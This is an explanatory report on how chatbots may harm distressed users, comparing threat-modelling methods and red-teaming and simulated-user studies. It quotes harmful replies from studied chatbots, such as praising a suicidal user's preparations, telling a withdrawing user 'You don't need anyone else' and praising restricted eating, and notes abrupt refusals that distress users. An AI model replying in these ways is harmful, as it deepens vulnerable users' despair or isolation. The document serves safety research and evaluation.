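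### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

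In a filing in the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs cite OpenAI's August 2025 claim that it had more than 700 million weekly users. Of 700 million users, 0.15% is about 1.05 million people a week and 0.07% is about 490,000. These groups may overlap, and many of the same people may appear week after week, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how they are measured can change the results substantially.

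The first two estimates describe distress that people express in conversations, and ChatGPT may have played no part in it. Someone who mentions suicidal plans may leave the conversation feeling better, worse or the same. Attachment is more plausibly an effect of the product, but a strong attachment does not always harm the user. The estimates do show that a company running a chatbot of this size should expect people in danger to use it every day. A threat model that assumes a calm and healthy user will be wrong about a very large number of people.

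### What would show that a chatbot caused harm

Nobody can see how an injured person would have fared without the chatbot. Comparing heavy users with other people can mislead, because distressed people may turn to chatbots more often. Heavy use and poor mental health would then go together even if chatbots were harmless.

A suicide shortly after chatbot use does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed to it. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at roughly nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. If the same rate applied to 700 million ChatGPT users, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would have used it shortly before their deaths. The actual number may be higher or lower, but a list of such cases cannot show whether ChatGPT adds to it.

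The details of a single case can help show whether a chatbot contributed to a user's harm. Investigators can check whether a delusion first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, whether the chatbot discouraged the user from seeking help, and whether the user soon acted on its advice. Medical records and witnesses can show how the user was doing before the conversations. This evidence might persuade a civil court, which generally asks what is more likely than not, but it would not show how often such cases occur.

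To estimate an effect across many users, researchers would ideally assign similar people to different chatbots at random and compare what happens to them. This is very difficult when injuries are rare. Suppose a serious injury affects 10 in every 100,000 users a year (p₁ = 0.0001), and a sycophantic chatbot raises this to 15 (p₂ = 0.00015). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² people in each group, or 784,000, for a year.

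Universities can't easily run a trial of that size, but a large AI company could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first. The company would also need to find out what happened to them after they closed the app, which raises questions of privacy and consent. Tests with simulated users are much easier, but they show only what a model writes, not how it affects a reader.

Engineers do not need to wait for such a trial before fixing a dangerous reply. Security teams routinely repair vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited, because they can see how an attack would work. Engineers should likewise fix a chatbot that reliably encourages a suicidal user. Better estimates of harm matter more when a company is deciding how much to spend or whether a safeguard is worth its side effects.

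### Experiments, including evidence of benefit

In one of the larger experiments on everyday chatbot use, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

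People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so this does not show that heavy use made them lonely, since lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether chatbots in general do more harm than good. With fewer than a thousand people, it was far too small to measure rare injuries.

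Chatbots can also help people. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks of access or a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about 6 points in the Therabot group and by fewer than 3 in the waiting group.

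The trial assigned people to Therabot or a waiting list at random, so it is much stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation with heavy use. Part of the improvement may have come from expecting help, since the people on the waiting list knew they were not getting any. The researchers also supervised the conversations, so the trial is a poor guide to what happens when someone confides in a general-purpose chatbot without supervision.

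The trial nevertheless complicates the case for strict safeguards. A chatbot that ended every conversation about despair would avoid some dangerous replies, but it would also turn away people it might have helped. Zhu and colleagues point to emerging evidence that abrupt refusals can cause distress. A company that counted only harmful replies would miss both problems.

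## Threat models in which a person is what needs protecting

A company that wants to stop its chatbot from injuring people has to work out beforehand how an injury might happen. Security engineers do this with threat models, some of which already include injuries to people. But those models involve another person, usually an attacker, while the lonely teenager's case involves only the teenager and the chatbot.

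### Injuries that security engineers already count

Medical devices are the clearest precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, treats cybersecurity as part of their safety. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, says manufacturers should look for ways that threats could exploit vulnerabilities and harm patients. The harm may be indirect. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients to another hospital as an example of how delayed care can put people at risk.

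How much security a device needs depends on how people use it. In the FDA's example, a simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but one in a safety-critical control loop needs many more. A chatbot's risks change similarly when a teenager who opened it for homework begins to confide in it, even though it has no new connections.

The FDA treats security risk management and safety risk management as distinct because the possible harms and the factors that determine the risk can differ. It wants manufacturers to check that a measure against one kind of risk does not create another. For instance, a password on an infusion pump might keep out an attacker but delay a nurse in an emergency.

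ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets a similar precedent. Engineers assume that an attack has succeeded and rate its consequences for road users in four categories: safety, finance, operation and privacy. The safety rating runs from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones. The scale comes from the older discipline of preventing crashes caused by faulty electronics, so it suits physical injuries better than psychological harms such as delusions.

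Security researchers later turned to studying harm between people who know each other. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) examines cases where a partner, parent, child or friend invades someone's privacy. Many ordinary defences fail in these cases. A security question about a first pet does not keep out a husband who remembers the pet, and a strong password is little use to a woman whose partner can force her to reveal it.

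Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. The analyses covered 29 kinds of threat actor and 100 types of threat, but domestic abusers were almost entirely absent. The researchers had been thorough, but they had mostly imagined attackers who were strangers. Levy and Schneier argue that intimate threats are far more common than many of the threats that dominate security discussions, though they accept that intimate threats are hard to count. In one survey they cite, 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year.

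Other researchers have studied *at-risk users*, people who face more danger online than most because of who they are, what they do, where they live or whom they live with. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper), Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) reviewed 85 papers on 31 groups, including children, refugees, activists and survivors of partner abuse. They criticise existing threat models for tending to focus on a mythical "average user" and identify ten factors that raise a person's risk. These include social factors such as stigma, relationship factors such as knowing the attacker, and personal circumstances such as being short of time or money.

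A person can also be at risk because the same attack would hurt them more than it would hurt others. *SoK* (Bellini, Tseng and colleagues, 2023), another survey, includes such people in its definition of who is at risk and gives children as an example. It also counts psychological and emotional damage as harm. Both ideas apply to the teenager, but the definition requires a "digitally-mediated attack".

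All these precedents involve a human adversary, though some researchers no longer require the adversary to be malicious. Warford and colleagues use "attacker" for anyone who creates a digital-safety problem for an at-risk user, whatever their intent. Levy and Schneier use the word similarly. In one of their examples, a governor of Alabama's texts to a lover appeared on his wife's iPad because the devices synchronised, and his wife may not have been trying to find out anything. The danger in these cases still comes from what another person learns or does, whereas the teenager's case involves no such person.

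### What changes without an adversary

An organisation can specify how a database should behave and restore it from a backup if something goes wrong, but it can do neither for a person. Engineers also lack a short list of properties to preserve in a person, like the one they have for information. In *SoK*, a survey of threat models built around people, Usman and Zappala use four categories of harm from earlier research: physical, emotional, relational and financial. These help a team consider a wide range of harms, but reducing one kind can increase another. For example, a chatbot that comforts a teenager may also make them less likely to ring a friend.

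The danger also comes from the chatbot's normal behaviour. In the attack on Advanced, the software supplier, engineers could point to an account that lacked multi-factor authentication, but in the teenager's case nothing may be broken. Khlaaf considers techniques borrowed from hardware safety unsuitable for finding the harms of AI. One such technique is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each component might fail and what would follow. Khlaaf's reason is that hardware components fail at random and at measurable rates, while software failures are systematic, meaning that they follow from the design and recur until someone changes it. A chatbot's replies vary randomly, so a bad one may look like a random failure, but a tendency to agree with unhappy people is systematic.

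Many security controls separate people who should have access from people who should not, but the teenager should have access. They also supply the messages that steer the conversation, and they may welcome the replies, because agreement is a relief to someone who feels that nobody listens. Protecting a user may mean withholding something they want, a conflict that rarely arises with the owner of a database, and an adult could reasonably resent it. Levy and Schneier describe a similar difficulty with parents who track their children, where the same monitoring can be both care and intrusion, and they find no clear rule for telling one from the other.

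Susceptibility varies much more between people than between copies of the same software. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's agreeableness injures 1 in 10,000 ordinary users but 1 in 50 users who are already thinking of suicide. Suppose too that the second group makes up 0.15% of users, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Among a million users, the chatbot would injure 30 of the 1,500 in this group and about 100 of the other 998,500. The 0.15% would therefore suffer 23% of the injuries, and a team that modelled only the average user would miss those injuries.

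A person can also move from one group to the other. The teenager may be resilient in May and fragile in October, after a bereavement or a bad month at school, without telling the chatbot. Warford and colleagues' ten factors are reasons someone might attract an attack or find it hard to resist one. None of them is a state of mind, so a team that used the list unchanged would not account for despair.

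Another problem is that harm can build up over time. Security teams usually begin a threat model with a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, where it goes and who can access it on the way. The diagram looks the same on the teenager's first night and their hundredth, although the danger has grown. A filter that judges replies one at a time has the same weakness. If it blocks any reply with a danger score above 7 out of 10, it will pass hundreds that score 3. Those replies may together cause an injury, depending on their order and on what else is happening in the teenager's life, so the team has to model the whole course of the conversations.

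There may also be no moment when the system was clearly compromised. After a break-in, investigators can try to find out when the attacker got in, and engineers can restore a copy of the system from before that date. The teenager's decline has no such date, since it might have begun with the chatbot's first bleak reply or its twentieth, or before they had opened the app. A company can still choose when to act, such as at the first mention of suicide, but that choice is a judgement about people, and the company will act too late for some users and too early for others.

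### The teenager's case analysed in three ways

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modelling, reduces the work to four questions. In Usman and Zappala's version, the questions are what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a decent job of the analysis. None of them mentions an attacker. The checklists that teams use to answer the second question introduce attackers.

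The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which security teams have used for more than 25 years. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. A team takes each part of its data flow diagram and asks whether each kind could occur there. For the teenager's chatbot, the answers might look like this:

- **Spoofing** means pretending to be someone or something else. A classmate who knows the teenager's password could log in as them, or the teenager could pretend to be an adult.
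- **Tampering** means altering data or software without permission. Someone could change the notes that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next.
- **Repudiation** means denying having done something when nobody can prove otherwise. If the company kept poor records, it could deny that its chatbot sent a particular reply.
- **Information disclosure** means revealing information to someone who should not have it. A hacker or a curious employee could read what the teenager has confided.
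- **Denial of service** means stopping people from using a system. An attacker could knock the chatbot offline on a night when the teenager is relying on it.
- **Elevation of privilege** means gaining powers that one should not have. A user could get the chatbot to carry out commands that only the company's staff may give.

Some of these threats affect the teenager's safety as well as their privacy. A false age could switch off protections for children, and missing records could prevent anyone from finding out what went wrong. But a team could eliminate all six kinds of threat and still have a chatbot that tells a distressed teenager that life is hopeless. Counting this as tampering with the teenager's beliefs would make the term so broad that it would also apply to gloomy novels.

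Shostack (2026) recognises that STRIDE does not cover everything that can go wrong with a language model. *PHANTOM-B* supplements it with a checklist of eight prompts: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. A team applies them to the parts of a product that use a language model and still uses STRIDE for the whole system. The checklist is for organisations that use a model in their own product, whether they run it themselves or pay another company for access, and not for companies that train models.

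Hallucination is the most useful of the eight here. The word usually refers to invented facts, but Shostack also includes outputs that defy common sense, and one of his examples is a model that encourages people to kill themselves. A team that asked how bad the chatbot's hallucinations could get might well think of this, but would be less likely to think of a reply that kindly agrees that school is pointless and people let you down. That reply contains no plain error, and some sensible adults hold the same opinion.

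Anthropomorphization means treating a non-human thing as if it were human, and over-reliance means trusting a model's output too much. Shostack is mainly concerned with how these affect organisations, though both also seem to fit the teenager's case. Under the first heading, he warns that staff who think of a model as a thinking being may expect it to feel guilt and behave accordingly. He also notes that chatbots call themselves "I" and that people pay more attention to the human-sounding answer than to the small warning beneath it. Under over-reliance, his examples include badly written press releases and code that nobody has reviewed. Shostack intends the items as prompts for thought, not categories, so a team could fairly extend both to a user who believes that the chatbot cares about them and has stopped talking to anyone else. But a team worried only about its own business could complete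 the exercise without considering the user's health.

Someone using PHANTOM-B could also easily overlook what the chatbot fails to do. The prompts mostly concern bad outputs and misplaced trust, but the teenager may come to harm partly because the chatbot never suggests speaking to a doctor. PHANTOM-B is new, and although Shostack rates it as easy to learn and use, he reports no trial of how many problems teams find with it.

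*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, begins with the injury to be prevented. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, in which an accident can happen even when every part works. Khlaaf lists it among the techniques engineers need for such dangers. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature by switching a boiler on and off in response to a sensor. If the sensor is beside a draughty window, the thermostat will overheat the room even though nothing has broken.

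An STPA team first decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as a user's death or serious psychological injury. It then identifies the hazards that could lead to them, such as the chatbot deepening the despair of someone in danger. Next it draws the control structure, which shows who or what influences whom and what information comes back. The company shapes the chatbot through training, hidden instructions and filters, and the chatbot influences the teenager through its replies. The teenager's messages go back to the chatbot, and figures on usage and complaints go back to the company. Parents, friends and doctors belong in the drawing too, although they may receive no information.

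The team then considers each action in the drawing and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities:

- **The action does not happen when it should.** The teenager describes a plan for suicide, and the chatbot does not direct them to help.
- **The action happens when it should not.** The chatbot agrees that life is hopeless.
- **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The chatbot recites a helpline number at the first mention of a bad day, so the teenager has learned to ignore it by the time they need it.
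- **The action stops too soon or goes on too long.** The chatbot ends a conversation just after the teenager has admitted to being in danger, or keeps them talking until four in the morning.

Finally, the team asks why each unsafe action might occur. The chatbot receives only what the teenager types, which may not include the fact that they have stopped eating. Its filter may check only one reply at a time. The company may interpret long nightly conversations in its usage figures as a sign of a satisfied customer, the same kind of mistake as in the thermostat example. Each explanation suggests something to change, and some of the changes lie outside the model.

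STPA fits a chatbot imperfectly. A thermostat controls a boiler, but a teenager can ignore a chatbot's reply, argue with it or close the app, so "control" is too strong a word for what the chatbot does. STPA also gives no probabilities. And the team needs to know a good deal about distressed teenagers to recognise an unsafe reply, because the procedure includes no guidance on when sympathy becomes harmful.

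The table compares what teams would probably notice if they used each approach in the ordinary way.

| What could go wrong | STRIDE | PHANTOM-B | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals the conversations | Yes, as information disclosure | Yes, under missing security engineering | Only if the team counts loss of privacy as a loss |
| A stranger's planted text makes the chatbot cruel | Yes, as tampering or elevation of privilege | Yes, as prompt injection | Yes for the cruelty, but perhaps not for the stranger |
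| The chatbot openly encourages suicide | No, unless an attack causes it | Yes, as hallucination | Yes |
| The chatbot agrees more and more that life is hopeless | No | Perhaps, if the team extends the prompts to users | Yes, if the team considers the whole course of the conversations |
| The chatbot never directs the teenager to help | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The chatbot breaks off when the teenager is in danger | Only if the service goes down | Probably not | Yes |
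| Nobody can establish what the chatbot wrote | Yes, as repudiation | Perhaps, under missing security engineering | Perhaps, as missing feedback to the company |

This comparison is a worked example, not an experiment. Anyone filling in the table already knows how the teenager's story ends, which makes the right answers easier to find. A skilled team could also do better with any of the three methods than a careless one. But the pattern follows from where each method starts. A STRIDE team looks for ways to violate a system's properties, a PHANTOM-B team looks for known weaknesses of language models, and an STPA team looks for ways a person could get hurt. A company that could use only one method would find most of the teenager's problems with STPA, but might leave the conversations open to theft.

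### Whether threat modelling is the wrong tool

The table gives some support to Khlaaf's argument that security threat modelling, which aims to protect a system from its surroundings, is generally unsuited to measuring the harms an AI system causes. Khlaaf also criticises attempts to rank AI harms with scores that security teams devised for vulnerabilities.

She acknowledges that threat modelling can help prevent attacks that manipulate a model into causing harm, so she would keep it as one part of a wider safety assessment. In the teenager's case, this would mean starting with something like STPA, then using STRIDE to identify how an attacker could cause each hazard. A team that started with STRIDE would have no obvious point at which to add hazards that can occur without an attacker.

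Khlaaf also wants companies to define an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For a chatbot, the domain would include its purpose and its users, including their age and health. A company might then say that it designed and tested its chatbot to help healthy teenagers with homework, and that months of conversation about despair are outside the domain.

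Such a statement would show the company what it had not tested. But the company could also use it as an excuse, even though teenagers do not read design documents and can confide in a homework assistant anyway. The FDA's guidance helps guard against this by including "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and both the intended and actual environments of use among the factors that determine how much security a device needs. A chatbot company with millions of users can foresee that some of them will talk to the chatbot about being unhappy.

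Khlaaf's objection is strongest against STRIDE-style threat modelling. Another kind starts from people: Usman and Zappala define *human-centred threat modelling* as a process for identifying how people perceive and respond to risks to themselves. They screened about 9,200 papers from conferences on security, privacy and human-computer interaction, studied 78 in depth, and built a four-part framework from those 78. *Context* is the person's circumstances, *threats* are what could harm them, *protective strategies* are what they do about it, and *reflection* is their view of what works and what should change.

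Threat models in this research do not always include an adversary. Of the 78 papers, 22 explicitly described their work as threat modelling, and only 13 of those included adversaries. The framework includes "actors", but these can be benign people or organisations whose actions have unintended bad effects. A chatbot company fits that description. Khlaaf's account of the aims of threat modelling is therefore accurate for most security teams, but it does not cover everything researchers now call threat modelling.

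Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, interviewed 23 researchers who do human-centred threat modelling. They explain that in systems threat modelling the security engineer is the expert, with a catalogue of known threats, whereas in human-centred threat modelling the participants are the experts on their own risks. These threats can be emotional or relational as well as technical, and they depend on the person's situation. For example, a team following this approach would talk to lonely teenagers about how they use chatbots before drawing any diagrams.

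The results can be hard to reduce to a list of dangers and defences. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops with 33 young women living alone in China. The women described threats from delivery drivers, online blackmailers, companies and the state. Many of their defences also created problems. Smart-home devices helped them feel safer but created new risks to their privacy, and the online communities that supported them also spread frightening stories. The teenager's chatbot may likewise be worsening their despair while also being the only thing they have found that helps them through the night. A team that classed it simply as a threat would misunderstand why they keep returning to it.

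Human-centred threat modelling has a serious weakness in this case, however, because Usman and Zappala's framework covers only threats that people perceive. They left out studies that found dangers by observing people's behaviour or identifying their misconceptions, though they accept that such studies are a useful complement. If asked what worries them, a teenager who finds the chatbot comforting will probably not mention its agreement, and may well say that their parents could read the conversations. A team that relied only on this answer would strengthen confidentiality, although the danger comes from the chatbot's agreement.

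People who have recovered may see the danger more clearly, and so may relatives. Researchers have already gathered some such accounts, including in Chandra and colleagues' survey of bad psychological experiences with chatbots. But Bellini and colleagues warn that asking people to recount their worst experiences can distress or re-traumatise them, and that poor advice from a researcher can leave them worse off. The researchers whom Usman and colleagues interviewed described their own emotional strain and the difficulty of getting anyone to act on their findings.

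Human-centred threat modelling therefore answers only part of Khlaaf's objection. It shows that a threat model can be about harm to a person and need not include an attacker, but not that threat modelling can measure such harm. Interviews with a few dozen people cannot establish how often a chatbot injures its users. They can supply knowledge that an STPA team lacks, such as which replies hurt, who is fragile, and why someone would ignore a helpline number. A company could use the interviews to decide which losses and unsafe actions to look for, and then use STPA to trace the causes. Speaking to people such as lonely teenagers first would matter much more than whether the company called the result a threat model or a safety assessment.

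Safety engineers normally decide how much risk is tolerable and then check that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf acknowledges that they can do neither reliably with AI, because its failures are too novel and unpredictable to quantify as engineers do for industrial control systems. Khlaaf's underlying reason is that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team could therefore complete a careful STPA, correctly conclude that the chatbot might encourage a teenager's despair, and still not know whether this would happen to one user in a hundred or one in a million.

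## Testing for harm when nobody is attacking

After a team works out how its chatbot might deepen a teenager's despair, it still has to find out whether this happens, and how often. Security engineers and AI companies both use *red teaming*, which sounds suited to this, but they mean different things by the term.

### Two meanings of red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which one team plays the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the term to cybersecurity and then to AI, where few people knew it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

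In security, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test how well it detects and responds to the attack. If a red team had broken into Advanced, the NHS software supplier, before the real hackers did, it would have reported the account that lacked multi-factor authentication. It would also have reported how long staff took to notice the intruders and whether they then disabled the right account.

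In AI, red teaming usually means sending a model many prompts and looking for harmful replies, after which the developers adjust the model. Khlaaf objects to calling this red teaming, because it explores what harm a model might do rather than measuring how ready the model is to resist an attack. She thinks the right name is probably *boundary testing* or *stress testing*, in which engineers feed a system extreme or unusual inputs to discover unknown ways it can fail. She worries that a term borrowed from security implies a rigour that the work lacks, and so gives false assurance.

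If she is right, people should read the results more cautiously. A harmful reply proves that the model can produce one, but not how often it does, because the testers picked prompts that were likely to cause trouble. Finding no harmful replies shows only that these testers got none with these prompts in the time they had. Neither result shows whether the company would notice a user in danger. To learn that, the company would need something closer to the security exercise. An actor might play a despairing sixteen-year-old on the live service for several weeks, without the staff knowing, while someone recorded whether anybody noticed and what they did.

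In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) also criticise how loosely companies use the term "red teaming". They think the term has some value as a broad label, but that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but don't protect much.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) defends the term "AI red teaming", arguing that the work is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that separating the two communities weakens both. Cyber red teams cover more stages of an attack, but none of the papers it reviewed described a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. AI red teams tend to neglect the ordinary software around the model. This is a good argument for joint teams against attackers, but it does not help much in a case like the teenager's, where nobody is attacking.

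Microsoft's AI red team already tests for harm without an attacker. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that their testers may imitate a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The testers have played people who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. The team thinks a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it, and complains that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent. The team still uses vocabulary drawn from attacks, so it lists the role-play in the distressed-user exercise under "Defense Evasion". But the exercise shows that a security team can test for this kind of harm. Khlaaf could accept that and still object to the claims companies base on such tests.

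### Why a hostile tester would miss the teenager

A typical attack test starts with a list of things the model must not produce. The tester tries to obtain each one, and a judge marks every reply as a success or a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts marked as successes. The teenager asks for nothing on the list. They write that school is pointless and the chatbot agrees, but the judge would not mark that reply as a success.

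Adding the teenager's messages to the test one at a time would not help much, because the danger builds up over many replies. A hostile tester also tends to stop or change tactics after getting the forbidden reply, while the teenager keeps talking.

The earlier conversation can change how a model answers the same message. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, and had other models answer the users' messages in place of the original chatbot. When they included 350 more messages from earlier in the conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A tester who started a new conversation for every prompt would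 have missed this increase.

### Two studies with simulated users

Researchers can test long conversations without endangering anyone by having a language model play the user. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 reported cases of harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. One appears to be the disputed *Raine* case, whose allegations no court has tested.

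GPT-5 rewrote each of the 18 cases five times for each of 24 kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and income, giving 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the user's side of each conversation, in which the user's condition worsened through stages taken from clinical research. Four models supplied the replies: GPT-5, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a modified model that people use for companionship and role-play. This produced 157,054 exchanges.

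GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither, leaving out the opening small talk. It rated 37.0% of the replies as making harm more likely and 53.0% as making it less likely. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies made harm less likely, compared with 25.8% of Euryale's. Euryale alone produced 40.6% of the harmful replies, so the overall share of harmful replies would have been much lower with a different model in its place.

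The researchers used a clustering program, which groups similar texts, to sort the 51,693 harmful replies into fifteen patterns in four categories.

| Category | Patterns | Share of harmful replies | What the replies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional minimisation | 2 | 35.1% | Treated serious distress as manageable or as an interesting observation |
| Maladaptive support | 9 | 29.8% | Gave comfort without guidance, encouraged avoidance, confirmed paranoid ideas or simply refused to help, among other things |
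| Aggression escalation | 2 | 22.5% | Presented anger or violence as justified |
| Eating disorder enablement | 2 | 12.6% | Praised restricted eating |

The fifteen patterns are not all distinct, since three share the label "Minimizing Emotional Distress". The individual replies are more instructive. In one scenario, a suicidal user describes setting bills to pay automatically, writing down passwords and labelling a folder of documents for a niece. Gemma praised these preparations as practical. The user never mentions suicide in that message, so a test that looked for alarming words would have found none.

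Most of the models that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested gave harmful replies less often once the danger was obvious, by which time a real user might be harder to help. GPT-5's rate of harmful replies fell from 20.8% in the first stage to 6.9% in the fourth, and Gemma's fell from 50.9% to 31.7%. Llama's rate also fell, but Euryale's rose. The researchers emphasise that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages, when the signs of distress were subtle, but this is weaker evidence because those stages probably contained about half of the messages.

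This does not necessarily contradict Moore and colleagues, who found that longer conversations made some behaviours worse. They kept the user's latest messages the same and added more history, whereas the simulated users became more explicit as they went on. Both effects could occur in one conversation. A chatbot might respond well when the teenager mentions suicide, after months in which the growing history had made its replies worse.

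In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested a finished product, the companion app Replika. They created nine personas. Eight were a man and a woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder), and the ninth was a man from the "incel" community, whose members often blame women for their own lack of romantic success. Language models wrote several descriptions of each persona, and a clinical psychologist chose the most plausible one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas, and a second program checked that each message suited the character. The personas first got to know Replika, then went through 25 risky scenarios, for a total of 1,674 exchanges.

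Replika was almost never hostile, and GPT-5 classified 90.9% of its replies as supportive or mirroring, meaning that they affirmed or echoed what the persona had written. GPT-5 classified 15.2% of all replies as harmful, though the study's breakdown by persona implies slightly fewer, 237 or about 14%. All but two of these 237 were supportive or mirroring, and the other two were among the 152 replies that redirected the persona, set a boundary or stayed neutral.

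Most of Replika's supportive replies were harmless. But when a persona stated an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of supportive replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% when a persona expressed a harmful belief.

The results for the two personas with depression are especially relevant to the teenager. None of Replika's replies was harmful when they expressed active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9% were when they were withdrawing from other people. One of the harmful replies was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each rate is based on only about 32 replies, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat test. But a company that tested only how Replika responded to active suicidal thoughts would have found no harmful replies.

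Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with 1,586 exchanges and classified 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Supportive replies to dangerous statements were again the main problem.

### How reliable the judges and simulated users are

In both studies, a language model decided which replies were harmful. Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 exchanges themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.8%. That figure doesn't show how many of the harmful replies GPT-5 caught, which would be more useful to know. If about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed on about 85%.

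Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their judge with clinical experts, and that GPT-5-mini may favour models from OpenAI, its maker. They also gave the judge a summary of the scenario instead of the earlier conversation, so that it would assess each reply independently. It could therefore recognise a bad reply to someone in a crisis, but not harm that built up over many mild replies.

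Using simulated users also limits what these tests can show. GPT-5 wrote all the users' messages in advance, so the users got worse however well a chatbot answered. The study shows how models reply to someone who is deteriorating, but not whether the replies caused the deterioration. Juneja and Lomidze's personas did respond to Replika, but Replika's messages do not comfort or hurt a model playing a depressed woman.

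Studies of other kinds of task suggest that simulated users often behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which models playing users wrote predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages. A real teenager might type four words, make a joke and stop replying for a week. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities, but warns that these users are not calibrated copies of real patients.

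It is hard to say whether such tests overstate or understate the danger. They steer every conversation towards trouble, so their rates of harmful replies are probably much higher than those in ordinary use. But the test conversations last only a few dozen messages, so they may miss harm that develops over several months.

Real chat logs avoid some of these problems because they preserve what people wrote, but they introduce others. When Moore and colleagues replayed their logs to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviours, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers had selected conversations in which the original chatbot behaved badly. But the replay lacked the product's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations, so it may understate the danger in some real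 products.

These tests are therefore much better for finding failures and comparing models than for estimating how many people a chatbot will injure.

### Testers find what their instructions ask for

The results also depend on what the testers are looking for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, the harm they named and whether they defined it. The researchers then had a model rewrite five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. A model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models, giving 22,500 attempts and 20,812 usable results.

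For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% when the instructions named only the general category, 16.0% when they named a narrower type and 22.7% when they named one specific harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more detail steadily lowered the rate. Across all three kinds, the success rate was 21.7% when instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was lower when instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones.

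The findings about examples and definitions are less certain than those about the level of detail, because the researchers set only the level of detail themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

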